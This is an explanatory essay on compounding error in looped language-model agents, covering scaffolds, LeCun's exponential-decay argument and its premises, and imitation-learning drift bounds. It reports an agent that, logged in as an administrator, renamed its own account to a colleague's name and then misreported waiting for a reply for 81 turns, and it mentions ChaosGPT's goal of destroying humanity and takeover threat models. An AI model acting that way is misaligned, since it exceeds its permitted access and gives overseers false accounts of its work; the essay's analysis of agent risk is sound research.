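# Compounding error and how far a looped language model can act

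## What it means for a language model to act in a loop

Compounding error is the drop in the chance of getting a task right as the number of steps grows. A typist who almost never hits a wrong key will still seldom type a whole book without a mistake. The idea applies to any task with many steps, but since about 2023 it has had a particular use in arguments about artificial intelligence. Engineers take a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have ordinary software call it repeatedly and carry out each action it proposes. Such a system can work at a task for hours. Some people who worry about dangerous AI think this turns a harmless program that answers questions into one that acts in the world. A common reply is that it can't act for long because its errors accumulate.

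### Tokens and the loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. A thousand tokens make about 750 English words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that produces its output this way, one token at a time with each depending on all the earlier ones, is called autoregressive. The model can't delete a token once it has been added, so if token 40 is a mistake, every later token is computed from text that contains it. The model can write a correction, but the mistake stays in the text.

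The model keeps nothing between calls. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog walkthrough that builds a small agent from scratch, demonstrates this. The blogger told the model that a shirt was blue, then asked in a separate call what color it was, and the model replied that it had no way to know. The fix was to send the whole conversation with every request, which is also how a chatbot seems to remember what you typed earlier.

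A language model only outputs text, but another program can act on that text. The programmer adds the description of a tool to the model's input, such as a function that reads a thermometer, along with a format for using it. When the model outputs text in that format, the surrounding code recognizes the request, runs the function and adds the result to the transcript. In the Educated Guesswork demonstration, the thermometer function wasn't connected to a thermometer and returned 25 every time, which the model reported as the temperature. The model had also filled in "living room" as the location, though nobody had mentioned a room.

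A language model acts as an agent when software calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the task and the tool descriptions, and the model outputs either a final message or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the transcript and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call to the model can cover. When the transcript grows too long, Codex therefore replaces it with a shorter version.

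Bolin calls the software around the model a harness. Safety researchers more often call it a scaffold, which *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) defines as the wrapper that repeats steps, stores memory, calls tools and determines the next step. The same paper notes that many commercial systems consist of a model plus a scaffold. The scaffold also determines what the system can affect. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the scaffold turns the model's output into real-world actions, and that a scaffold that passes on keyboard and mouse commands could in principle let a model do anything a remote worker does.

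The model and scaffold together make up the agent. People have disagreed about the meaning of "agent" for decades. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a definition after collecting 211 from Twitter: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally defines a run as the sequence of contexts that the loop produces, starting from the original input and growing until the agent halts, which is not guaranteed to happen.

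### A failing test

Suppose a small hotel-booking program has a function that calculates how many nights a guest stays. A test, which is code that checks other code, gives the function an arrival on March 30 and a departure on April 2, and passes only if the function returns 3. The test fails. Someone gives an agent the instruction "make the tests pass" and a tool that runs commands on the computer.

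On the first turn, the model outputs a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs it and appends the report to the model's input. The report shows that a function returned −28 instead of 3. On the second turn, the model outputs a command to display the file, which shows that the function subtracts one day of the month from the other, 2 minus 30. On the third turn, the model outputs an edit that adds 30 whenever the answer is negative, and a command to rerun the tests. The function now returns 2 instead of 3, because March has 31 days. On the fourth turn, the model changes the function to subtract full calendar dates and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fifth turn, it outputs a short message about the fix with no tool call, so the loop ends.

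This run succeeds despite a mistake because the failed test put evidence of the mistake into the transcript. Coding agents routinely recover this way. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes them running the code they write and correcting the errors. But if the test had used April 29 and May 2, the bad patch from the third turn would have given the correct answer, 3, because April has 30 days. The test would have passed, and the loop would have ended a turn earlier with a bug still in the program.

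A passing test is a common stopping point for a loop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of its coding agent, recommends criteria such as the number of tests passed, along with a cap like "stop after 5 tries". Without a cap, the model could have gone on patching indefinitely if it had never hit on the calendar dates. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a loop of this type can run away unless its builders limit the number of steps.

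The length of the run depends on the step, the unit over which we count errors. The run was four steps long in tool calls, one in subtasks, and 500 in tokens if each of the five responses came to about a hundred tokens. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single count defines a long task, and they add clock time and changes to outside systems as possible measures. They also point out that failures raise the count, so a task that needs twenty operations can take eighty if the agent keeps getting them wrong.

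### Agency for a few lines of code

The code that runs the loop can be very short. The loop in the Educated Guesswork walkthrough takes a couple of dozen lines. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, compares models by running them all in a deliberately bare loop of about 100 lines, with no special tools. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, this loop resolved 65% of the 500 problems in the benchmark's human-checked set, while Anthropic had reported 70% using its own private scaffold.

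Anyone can turn a language model that only answers prompts into an agent by writing a short scaffold that runs whatever the model proposes, without human approval. This undermines an old hope about safe AI, which *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes and argues against. The hope was to get the intelligence without the risk by building systems that only classify, predict or inform, and having humans approve and carry out every action. Calling a model "only a tool" is therefore not very reassuring, because it describes how someone is currently using the model.

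*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a thought-experiment essay about a text model with no wants, plans or memory. A user who needs paperclips is advised to buy them online and asks for a better way. The model replies with a short script that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to implement each idea, and runs the code. The model doesn't need to want anything to write this script, which is simply a good answer to the question. In the essay, the script then grows into something that kills everyone once it is run, which is much more speculative than the script itself. The essay also allows that the generated code might rest on a false assumption and the resulting errors might crash the whole thing.

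In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train a model that predicts the consequences of actions and has no stake in them. Any agency the system needs comes from explicit scaffolding with built-in checks. They say their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such systems to other work.

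*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reply to "only a tool", which is that companies are training models to take initiative because customers and investors want that. This may well be true, but the point about scaffolds would hold even for a model whose training had given it no initiative.

The public first saw such loops in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a video game company, posted Auto-GPT on March 30, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Around the same time, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima produced BabyAGI. He told Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, that he was not a software developer. The instructions posted with the *babyagi* code describe an infinite loop that takes the first task off a list, sends it to the model, and uses the results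 to create more tasks toward a fixed objective. Nakajima's original didn't carry out any of the model's responses, but other developers soon wrote versions that did.

*Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a forum post from those weeks, estimated that building such a system took about three days, with GPT-4 writing all the code for BabyAGI. The speed frightened its author, and so did ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT that somebody had given the goal of destroying humanity. ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons and tweeted rude things about people. The post called it "too stupid to get very far" but predicted that every improvement in the models would make it smarter.

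Most of the 2023 loops didn't get very far either. They repeated the same subtask endlessly and built on their own false statements. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was a large accidental bill. The forum post's author had predicted an internet full of such bots within a year, and later conceded that progress had been slower. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The basic loop is much the same as in 2023, but the models inside it are far better, partly because developers now train them for this kind of work.

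### Repetition and reliability

The failures of 2023 suggest an objection to this worry. A short script can turn a model into an agent that keeps going until something stops it, but the script doesn't make the agent reliable. Each step is another chance to go wrong. If later steps build on earlier ones, a long enough run will probably go off course somewhere, and the steps after that will only take it further off. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, expressed the best-known version of this argument as a formula.

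Wang and colleagues retell a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code over a simulated company's chat system, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied. Of the 98 actions it took in 22 minutes, only renaming the account and sending the message changed anything outside the agent. The failure came more from these two mistakes, which nothing later made the agent check, than from many small errors adding up. In the hotel program, by contrast, a test made the agent check its mistake within the same turn.

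Whether a looped model tries to reach a goal is a separate question from how many steps it can take before it fails. Trying to reach a goal means picking actions because they lead there and continuing after a setback. The argument from compounding error concerns only the number of steps. For example, ChaosGPT had a goal but made no progress toward it, while a payroll program can run millions of steps without error and nobody thinks it has a goal.

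How far a looped model can get matters for safety whatever its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expects any AI plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and to take a long time, so it considers systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous. If errors do limit the length of a run, that limit would protect people even from a system with terrible aims, for as long as it held. In February 2025, the paper said that the leading systems could plan effectively over only a fairly small number of steps, and that humans still did better on software tasks needing more than a few hours of work. Agents now finish day-long tasks, so that description is already out of date.

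## LeCun's argument and its premises

The formula comes from a debate about meaning. On March 24, 2023, Yann LeCun, of New York University and the technology company Meta, argued in public that language models need some contact with the physical world before they can understand language. The announcement by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, lists him first among the three speakers on that side. Afterwards he posted his slides with a short explanation, which the Japanese note page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He called the set of correct answers a tree and wrote e for the chance that any one token the model produces falls outside it. An answer n tokens long is then correct with probability

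P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The tree represents all the texts a model could produce. It starts at the prompt and branches at each step into every possible next token. Most paths through it are gibberish, and the correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. Because a model can't delete a token, it can't return to the smaller tree once it picks a token that rules out every correct answer.

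LeCun wrote that training could make e smaller but couldn't remove the problem. He said this was also true of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training favors outputs like those they rated highly. He thought solving the problem would require models that don't produce text autoregressively but are somehow still fluent.

LeCun has repeated the argument for years with small changes. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a set of notes from that May, records him as calling the problem unfixable with the current architecture and predicting a very short shelf life for autoregressive models. In a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, put the formula under the heading "Auto-Regressive Generative Models Suck!" and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". That slide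 gives no value for e and doesn't mention independence. But when he explained the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Yann Lecun*, he mentioned "a very strong assumption", which Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports was that the errors from token to token are independent. By September 10, 2025, when LeCun gave a seminar at NYU, the slide itself included the caveat, which the marketing trade site PPC Land quotes as "(assuming independence of errors)", but his conclusion was the same.

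Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, and *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) credit the argument to LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. This is probably a mistake. The abstract of the 2022 paper describes an architecture for agents that learn, reason and plan, and does not mention error rates. At Harvard, LeCun cited the paper for that architecture. On the slide with the formula, he cited a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on the limits of transformers, the type of neural network inside current language models. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, credit the argument to a LinkedIn post of May 2023. The March 2023 debate is the earliest date that LeCun's own words support.

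LeCun, who now runs the startup AMI Labs, has made a different criticism in 2026. In April he told an audience at Brown that almost none of the agents everyone is talking about can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that acting that way "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In a January interview quoted by New Savanna (2026), he said that language models "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do. This is hard to believe as stated, since agents now finish day-long software tasks. The criticism is also separate from the formula, because it would apply even to a run of a single step, and it has the opposite implication for safety. If the formula holds, an agent with bad aims will probably fail through its own errors before it gets far, whereas an agent that can't foresee consequences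 could do damage with its first command.

### Working the numbers

If every step has the same error rate e, the per-step reliability is p = 1 − e. The chance of a flawless run of n steps, meaning one with no errors, is pⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

How long can a run get before the chance of flawlessness falls to some chosen success rate s? Set p^n = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n ln(p) = ln(s). The horizon H, counted in steps, is then

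H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Both logarithms are negative, so H is positive. For an even chance of a flawless run with e = 1%, H is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69. For e = 0.1%, it is about 693. Much longer runs are unlikely to be flawless.

| Per-step error rate | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| 1% | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |
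| 0.01% | 1,054 | 6,931 | 23,025 |

The maximum run length depends heavily on s, the required probability of success. At s = 0.9, it is less than a sixth of what it is at s = 0.5.

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very nearly −e, so H is roughly −ln(s) / e, or about 0.69 / e for an even chance. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the reachable length. Going from 1% to 0.5% takes H from 69 steps to 138, and ten halvings would take it from 69 to about 71,000, although defenders of LeCun's argument tend to present this relationship as bad news because each halving is a big achievement and only doubles the length.

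The word "doomed" also assumes that e stays fixed while n grows. In that case the chance of a flawless run goes to zero for any e above zero, which is equally true of human typists. But nobody needs an agent to complete an infinitely long task, and for a task of 1,000 steps the chance rises from 0.004% at e = 1% to 37% at 0.1%, 90% at 0.01% and 99% at 0.001%. So the formula by itself doesn't set a limit on what language models can do. That depends on how small e is and how fast it is falling, and LeCun's slide doesn't address either.

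### What the formula assumes

The algebra is fine. Whether it describes a real model depends on four premises:

1. There is a definite unit, the step, and a definite fact about whether a given step was an error.
2. The error rate is the same at every step, whether early or late, easy or hard.
3. Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.
4. No later step can repair an error, so a run is correct only if it is flawless.

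Miranda identifies three assumptions, that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them, and proposes to test these experimentally. If a model working with a strict checker succeeds at long tasks at a rate above (1 − e)^n, and a process with some chance of recovery fits the results better, then the formula is wrong for that system even though its algebra is right.

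LeCun concedes more than he has to in his caveat about independence. Let e_t be the hazard rate, the chance of an error at step t given that there has been none so far. The chance of a flawless run of n steps is (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)...(1 − e_n), however much the steps influence one another. If the hazard rate never drops below some floor, say 0.1%, this chance is at most 0.999^n, so it shrinks at least exponentially with n. Correlation between errors is therefore not enough to refute the argument. An opponent has to show that the hazard rate keeps falling toward zero as the run goes on, or that errors don't ruin the run. A falling hazard rate can make a large difference. If it were 1% at the first step, 1/4 of 1% at the second, 1/9 of 1% at the third and so on, the chance of a flawless run would stay above 98% however long the run.

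### What counts as an error

LeCun's argument requires a sharp boundary between correct and incorrect answers. Some questions have one. If you ask for the capital of France and the model outputs "Lyon", the answer is wrong. But in the hotel-booking run, the agent's last message reported that it had fixed the program, and thousands of different messages would have done that equally well. Opening with "Fixed" rather than "The" would not have been an error, and even a spelling mistake would have left the program working.

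LeCun's definition of e covers only the tokens after which no correct answer is possible, which matters for anyone trying to estimate it. A natural measure is how often a model's choice of token differs from what a person wrote. That rate is large, but it is a poor estimate of e because most of the differences are harmless.

Arbuzov and colleagues build a model on this observation. They divide tokens into a minority of key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, and a majority that grammar and the preceding text nearly determine. With k key tokens among n, the formula becomes

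P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much smaller rate on the others. For the size of the minority they rely on a study that compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. Only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on the distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens tracked its performance on other tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.96 between its average surprise at them and its score, while prediction of the other 91% was close to useless as a guide.

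Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the rest never go wrong. The chance of a correct answer is 0.99^90, or 40%, where the original formula gives 0.004%. But if 9% of tokens are key tokens however long the text gets, the chance of success still decays exponentially, only eleven times more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens, k, has to grow more slowly than the length of the text, n, and Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success falls only as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, success falls faster than that but still much more slowly than exponentially. If k stops at some maximum, reliability stops falling once the model has made every decision that matters.

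This last possibility is the weakest part of the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues reason that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. That may be true of a book, where the later chapters restate and apply what the early ones settled. It seems doubtful for an agent, because a task is usually longer because it contains more decisions, as when an agent that fixes forty bugs has to find forty causes. Arbuzov and colleagues also admit that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the slower curves are conjectures that have not been fitted to data. They leave the link between tokens and an agent's reasoning steps to future work. Their division of tokens is still useful, because it shifts the question from how many tokens a run has to how many decisions it has.

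Whether the no-recovery premise holds also depends on which answers count as correct. Suppose a model writes a wrong sum, then points out the mistake, then gives the right sum and the right conclusion. If the tree includes only answers with no mistakes, this answer falls outside it. Slips then leave the tree fairly often, so e is substantial, but plenty of the answers outside the tree still end up right. If the tree instead includes every answer that comes out right in the end, leaving it is final by definition, but e counts only unrecoverable errors and could be very small. For pure text it could be close to zero, since a model with room left can nearly always write that the work so far is wrong and start again.

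The argument sounds strong when it combines the error rate from the strict reading with the finality from the lenient one. Chatbots make frequent mistakes, and a mistake that nothing can undo is fatal, but these are mostly different mistakes. The two kinds overlap more for an agent than for a chatbot, because some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

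### From tokens to actions

LeCun's e is an error rate per token. People who apply his argument to agents usually mean a rate per larger unit, such as a tool call or a subtask, and often carry the number over without converting it. The hotel-booking run had about 500 tokens, four steps with tool calls, and one subtask. With a 1% error rate per token, it would have a 0.7% chance of being flawless. With a 1% error rate per tool call, the chance would be 96%, and with 1% per subtask, 99%. A claim that a model is 99% reliable is therefore meaningless without a unit.

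Under the formula's premises, any wrong token ruins an action, so the reliability of an action that takes m tokens is the per-token reliability raised to the power m. With 100 tokens per action, 99% reliability per token gives 37% per action, and 99% reliability per action requires a per-token error rate of about 0.01%. If only one wrong token in fifty ruins the action, however, a 1% error rate per token means that about 2% of actions fail, instead of 63%. The conversion therefore also depends on the share of wrong tokens that do damage, which is hard to measure and probably varies a lot between tasks.

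Some errors are hardly visible at the level of tokens. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" made one such error. Each token in a rename command can be a sensible continuation of the one before, even when renaming the account is a terrible thing to do, so a count of odd-looking tokens would miss the error. To study how far an agent can act, it makes more sense to measure the error rate directly per action, or better still per decision.

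We can roughly check the per-token version by solving the formula for e. Codex can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. A run of 300 calls at 100 tokens each is 30,000 tokens long. If such a run succeeds half the time and every error is fatal, e can be no higher than about 1 in 43,000. The best models may be that reliable per token, or many of their errors may be harmless or get fixed. In either case, we can learn very little about the formula's e from how often chatbots visibly make mistakes.

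### A proof, and what it assumes

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the argument its most careful defense and addresses the objection that many answers are acceptable. Majumdar measures the distance between the model's output and a reference answer, and counts the output as acceptable if the distance is within some tolerance. The measure can be chosen to suit the task, such as the number of failed tests for code or the difference in meaning for prose. If it is based on meaning, paraphrases and synonyms add no distance. The distance grows only when the model commits to something from which it can't get back to the intended meaning.

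The main result assumes that at every step where the output is still acceptable, there is at least a chance ε that the next token will exceed the tolerance by itself. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most e^(−εL), where e ≈ 2.718. With ε = 0.1%, this limit is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The proof needs only this minimum chance of error at each step, so the errors don't have to be independent and the error rate doesn't have to be constant.

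The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is the floor on the error probability, which is hard to believe for single tokens, since the second half of a long word has practically no chance of ruining an answer. This isn't a serious problem for the argument, because a floor for every block of a hundred tokens would also give exponential decay, only at a slower rate.

Majumdar's other assumption is that adding tokens never brings the output closer to the reference, so later tokens never undo an earlier error. The hotel-booking run violates this assumption. Measured by failed tests, it was one failure away from its target after the third turn and none away after the fourth. Accepting the assumption means accepting that errors are permanent, which was already the most disputed premise. The proposition is valid and shows that the argument doesn't depend on errors being independent, but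 it can't settle whether it applies to real agents.

Majumdar takes this into account later in the paper by considering a checker that inspects the output from time to time and resets the accumulated error. Whether such a checker is possible depends on the task. In code, a line's correctness depends mostly on local properties, such as matching brackets and consistent types, so a checker can catch a mistake soon after it happens. In a poem, a word may be wrong because of a rhyme twenty lines away or a tone that the ending hasn't established yet. Majumdar also shows, under some simplifying assumptions, that an early error does bounded extra damage per unit of length when tokens depend only on their neighbors, and exponentially growing damage when every token depends on all the others. On this account, software is one of the easier environments for a looped model, and results from coding agents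 may overstate how far the same models could get on other tasks.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The 2023 post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, on the forum LessWrong, starts from a summary of LeCun's argument by a user called Razied, who agreed with him at the time. Razied adds a mechanism that the formula lacks. A language model predicts well when its context looks like the human text it learned from. Each token it generates takes the context slightly further from such text, and the model continues as if a person had written all of it. In Razied's chess example, ChatGPT would write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, a mistake that chess books don't make, and then base its next moves on a board without a queen.

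Razied thought a fix would need a dataset of model mistakes followed by corrections, many times bigger than the internet. If the problem is that the model has seen only good examples and never learned to recover from mistakes, then the cause is training by imitation, rather than generating text one token at a time, as LeCun argues. Razied makes this point in the comments. A model with plenty of experience correcting itself could stay coherent for a long time and still be autoregressive.

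The post's author replies that human language is rich enough to describe thought, including thought about one's own mistakes, so a model might learn to correct itself without a giant dataset. The author says this argument is at the hand-waving stage, which seems fair.

A commenter whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as Gwern, a well-known independent writer on AI, replied more bluntly that LeCun is "trivially wrong", and gave as proof that "inner monologue works". Inner monologue, now usually called chain of thought, means having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The model may reach a wrong result partway through and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer then goes up and comes down again, which is impossible if errors can only accumulate.

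I don't see how the strict reading of the argument can be right given this, as long as we care about the final answer. The lenient reading isn't affected, because a model that corrects its mistake never left the tree. But then the defender needs to estimate how often models make mistakes they can't correct, and the formula doesn't provide that estimate.

A defender of the argument replied that even if factual errors don't accumulate steadily, long model outputs could still become extremely improbable as human text, and models have no training on such text. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−nH_p), where H_p is the average surprise per token of human writing. A typical model output of the same length has a probability, as human text, of about exp(−n(D + H_q)), where H_q is the average surprise per token of the model's own writing and D measures how far the model's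 predictions differ from human ones. The ratio of the second probability to the first is exp(−nτ), with τ = D + H_q − H_p. Even if τ is only 0.01, a 1,000-token output is about 22,000 times less probable than typical human text of that length.

The calculation has a gap, because nothing guarantees that τ is positive. A model that always picks the likeliest next token produces text that is more probable than typical human writing, and often dull and repetitive. More importantly, improbable text isn't necessarily wrong. If someone uses "whilst" slightly more often than the average writer, a whole book by them will be extremely improbable by the average writer's standard, but it may be excellent. The post's author replies in much the same way that what matters is that each continuation makes sense, and that a good imitator can lead a different life from the person it imitates.

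The defender also repeated the chess experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 played about two dozen legal moves against a chess engine. After the engine took one of GPT-4's rooks, GPT-4 proposed three moves, all illegal. This result is about as consistent with a falling error rate as with inevitable collapse. By the end of the thread, the defender had become less convinced that language models were doomed, and said that claim was much stronger than what they believed.

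### Planning with a world model

LeCun's redesign replaces token prediction with planning. In the architecture he presented at Harvard, one module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the state that would follow from an imagined action. Other modules score the predicted states for progress toward the goal and for staying within safety limits. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the best total score before acting. He wants the world model to learn from video and other sensory data and to predict an abstract summary of what happens next that omits unpredictable details, like the movement of leaves in the wind.

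This avoids some of what he dislikes about language models. A planner can change the first action in a sequence after finding that it leads to trouble at the tenth, whereas a model cannot change its first token once it has produced it. But LeCun's slides describe planning over many steps as applying the same world model repeatedly, each time to the state it has just predicted. If each prediction has a chance e of being wrong in a way that matters, and nothing corrects it, the chance that a plan of n steps rests on correct predictions is (1 − e)^n.

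The problem can be worse with continuous quantities like positions and speeds. Suppose each prediction adds a small error, and the physical system multiplies the accumulated error by some factor at every step. With a factor of 1.1, the total after 50 steps is more than 1,100 times the error of a single prediction. With a factor of 0.9, it never exceeds ten times that error. The factor depends on the physical system, and a better architecture can't change it.

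LeCun identifies his scheme with model predictive control, a standard engineering method. An engineer using that method normally carries out only the first action or so of the plan, observes what happened, and plans again. The fresh observation keeps the errors from building up. A looped language model also gets a fresh observation every time a tool returns a result, so both designs can use this remedy.

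His other answer is to plan at several levels. On the podcast he used the example of traveling from New York to Paris. A person decides to go to the airport and catch a plane, and works out how to get up from the chair when the time comes. Nobody could plan the whole trip as millisecond-by-millisecond muscle movements, because that would take tens of millions of steps and require knowing the traffic in advance. Planning at several levels makes n small, which reduces the compounding error in the formula, but the higher levels leave out detail. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe these levels as less accurate representations that allow longer-term predictions. In the 2024 interview, LeCun said that nobody really knew how to build such a hierarchy in AI, though he allowed that a language model could handle the upper levels of a plan if its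 training had covered similar situations.

The system LeCun described for answering questions would still produce text one token at a time. It would improve an abstract representation of the answer until it scores well, then pass it to a simple autoregressive decoder that turns it into words. LeCun presumably hopes that all the decisions will have been made by then, leaving the decoder little to get wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues think something similar already happens inside ordinary language models, where a few key tokens settle the answer and the rest follow from them.

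In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun also narrowed his argument to pure language models. He said that these do no search, and that systems which generate many candidates and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that standard, an agent whose scaffold runs tests and sends back the failures is arguably not a pure language model either. The formula describes a model producing text with nothing to check it, but most of the agents people now worry about have something checking them at least some of the time.

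## What imitation-learning theory proves about drift

Razied's explanation for why a language model loses track of a chess game is that every odd move takes it further from anything in its training. Before language models existed, roboticists had the same problem with machines that learn by copying a person. Suppose engineers record a careful driver for many hours and train a network to predict the steering from the view through the windshield. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recordings show the road from there. When the network drives, it sooner or later steers slightly wrong and the car moves toward the edge. The recordings contain hardly any views from the edge and hardly any examples of steering back, so the network's next prediction is worse than usual. The car moves further out, and the view becomes even less like the recordings.

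LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the run. With drift, it rises after the first mistake. Researchers have studied this case since at least 2010 and have proved a good deal about when drift has to happen and when it doesn't.

### Next-token training as imitation

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and imitation learning means training a policy from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, splits the demonstrations into separate examples, each pairing a situation with the expert's action, and trains the policy to predict the action from the situation. Standard prediction methods assume that the situations in use will resemble those in training. This assumption fails when the policy acts, because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

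Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token of human text, which is also behavior cloning. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treat the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the writer of the training text as the expert. The environment only appends the chosen token. In training, the model predicts each token from text a person wrote, but in use it predicts from text that includes its own output. Language researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token training the same way, and cite LeCun among those who have speculated that the resulting errors are a fundamental limitation.

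### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much drift can cost. Take a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ε be the average chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured only in situations that the expert reaches. Then the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The proof has three steps:

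1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation that the expert reaches. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, its error rate at step t in the expert's situations.
2. After a mistake at step t, assume the worst, which is that this step and every later one cost the maximum of 1. That adds T − t + 1, which is at most T.
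3. Adding over all steps, the expected extra cost is at most T(ε_1 + ε_2 + ... + ε_T). The average of the ε_t is ε, so their sum is εT, and the total is εT².

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long the damage lasts. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a shorter version of the argument for a constant error rate ε. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that fails at every step from then on loses T − t + 1 steps. If ε is 0.1%, it loses 4.9 steps on average in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

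LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, gives the chance of a flawless run. Ross and Bagnell's bound also uses an error rate and a number of steps, but it limits the total damage, including the damage done after the first mistake. At 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a flawless run is 90%, and the 4.9 lost steps come entirely from the other 10% of runs. The bound is only an upper limit, so a learner that makes a mistake and recovers at once may do total damage far below εT², even though its run is no longer flawless.

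If only the success of the whole task matters, a failure counts as 1 in total rather than 1 per step. Step 2 then adds 1 instead of T, and the bound becomes εT, which for small εT is close to LeCun's chance of at least one mistake, 1 − (1 − ε)^T. The bound grows quadratically only when every bad step counts. The agent that renamed its own account and spent the rest of its run waiting for a reply is close to the worst case.

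*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors can compound this badly, citing a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The paper's formula for the expected number of wrong answers fits a task in which one mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the expected number is 284, compared with one if the mistakes were independent.

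Arora and colleagues looked for this growth in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their expert was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on the text collection that supplied their prompts, which let them compute the expert's probabilities. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages, let it continue up to 512 tokens, and added up how far its predictions differed from the expert's. They report that the accumulated error grew nearly quadratically. The excess over linear growth was 61% when the software always picked the most likely token, 70% with beam search (which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable), and 25% when it chose tokens fairly randomly.

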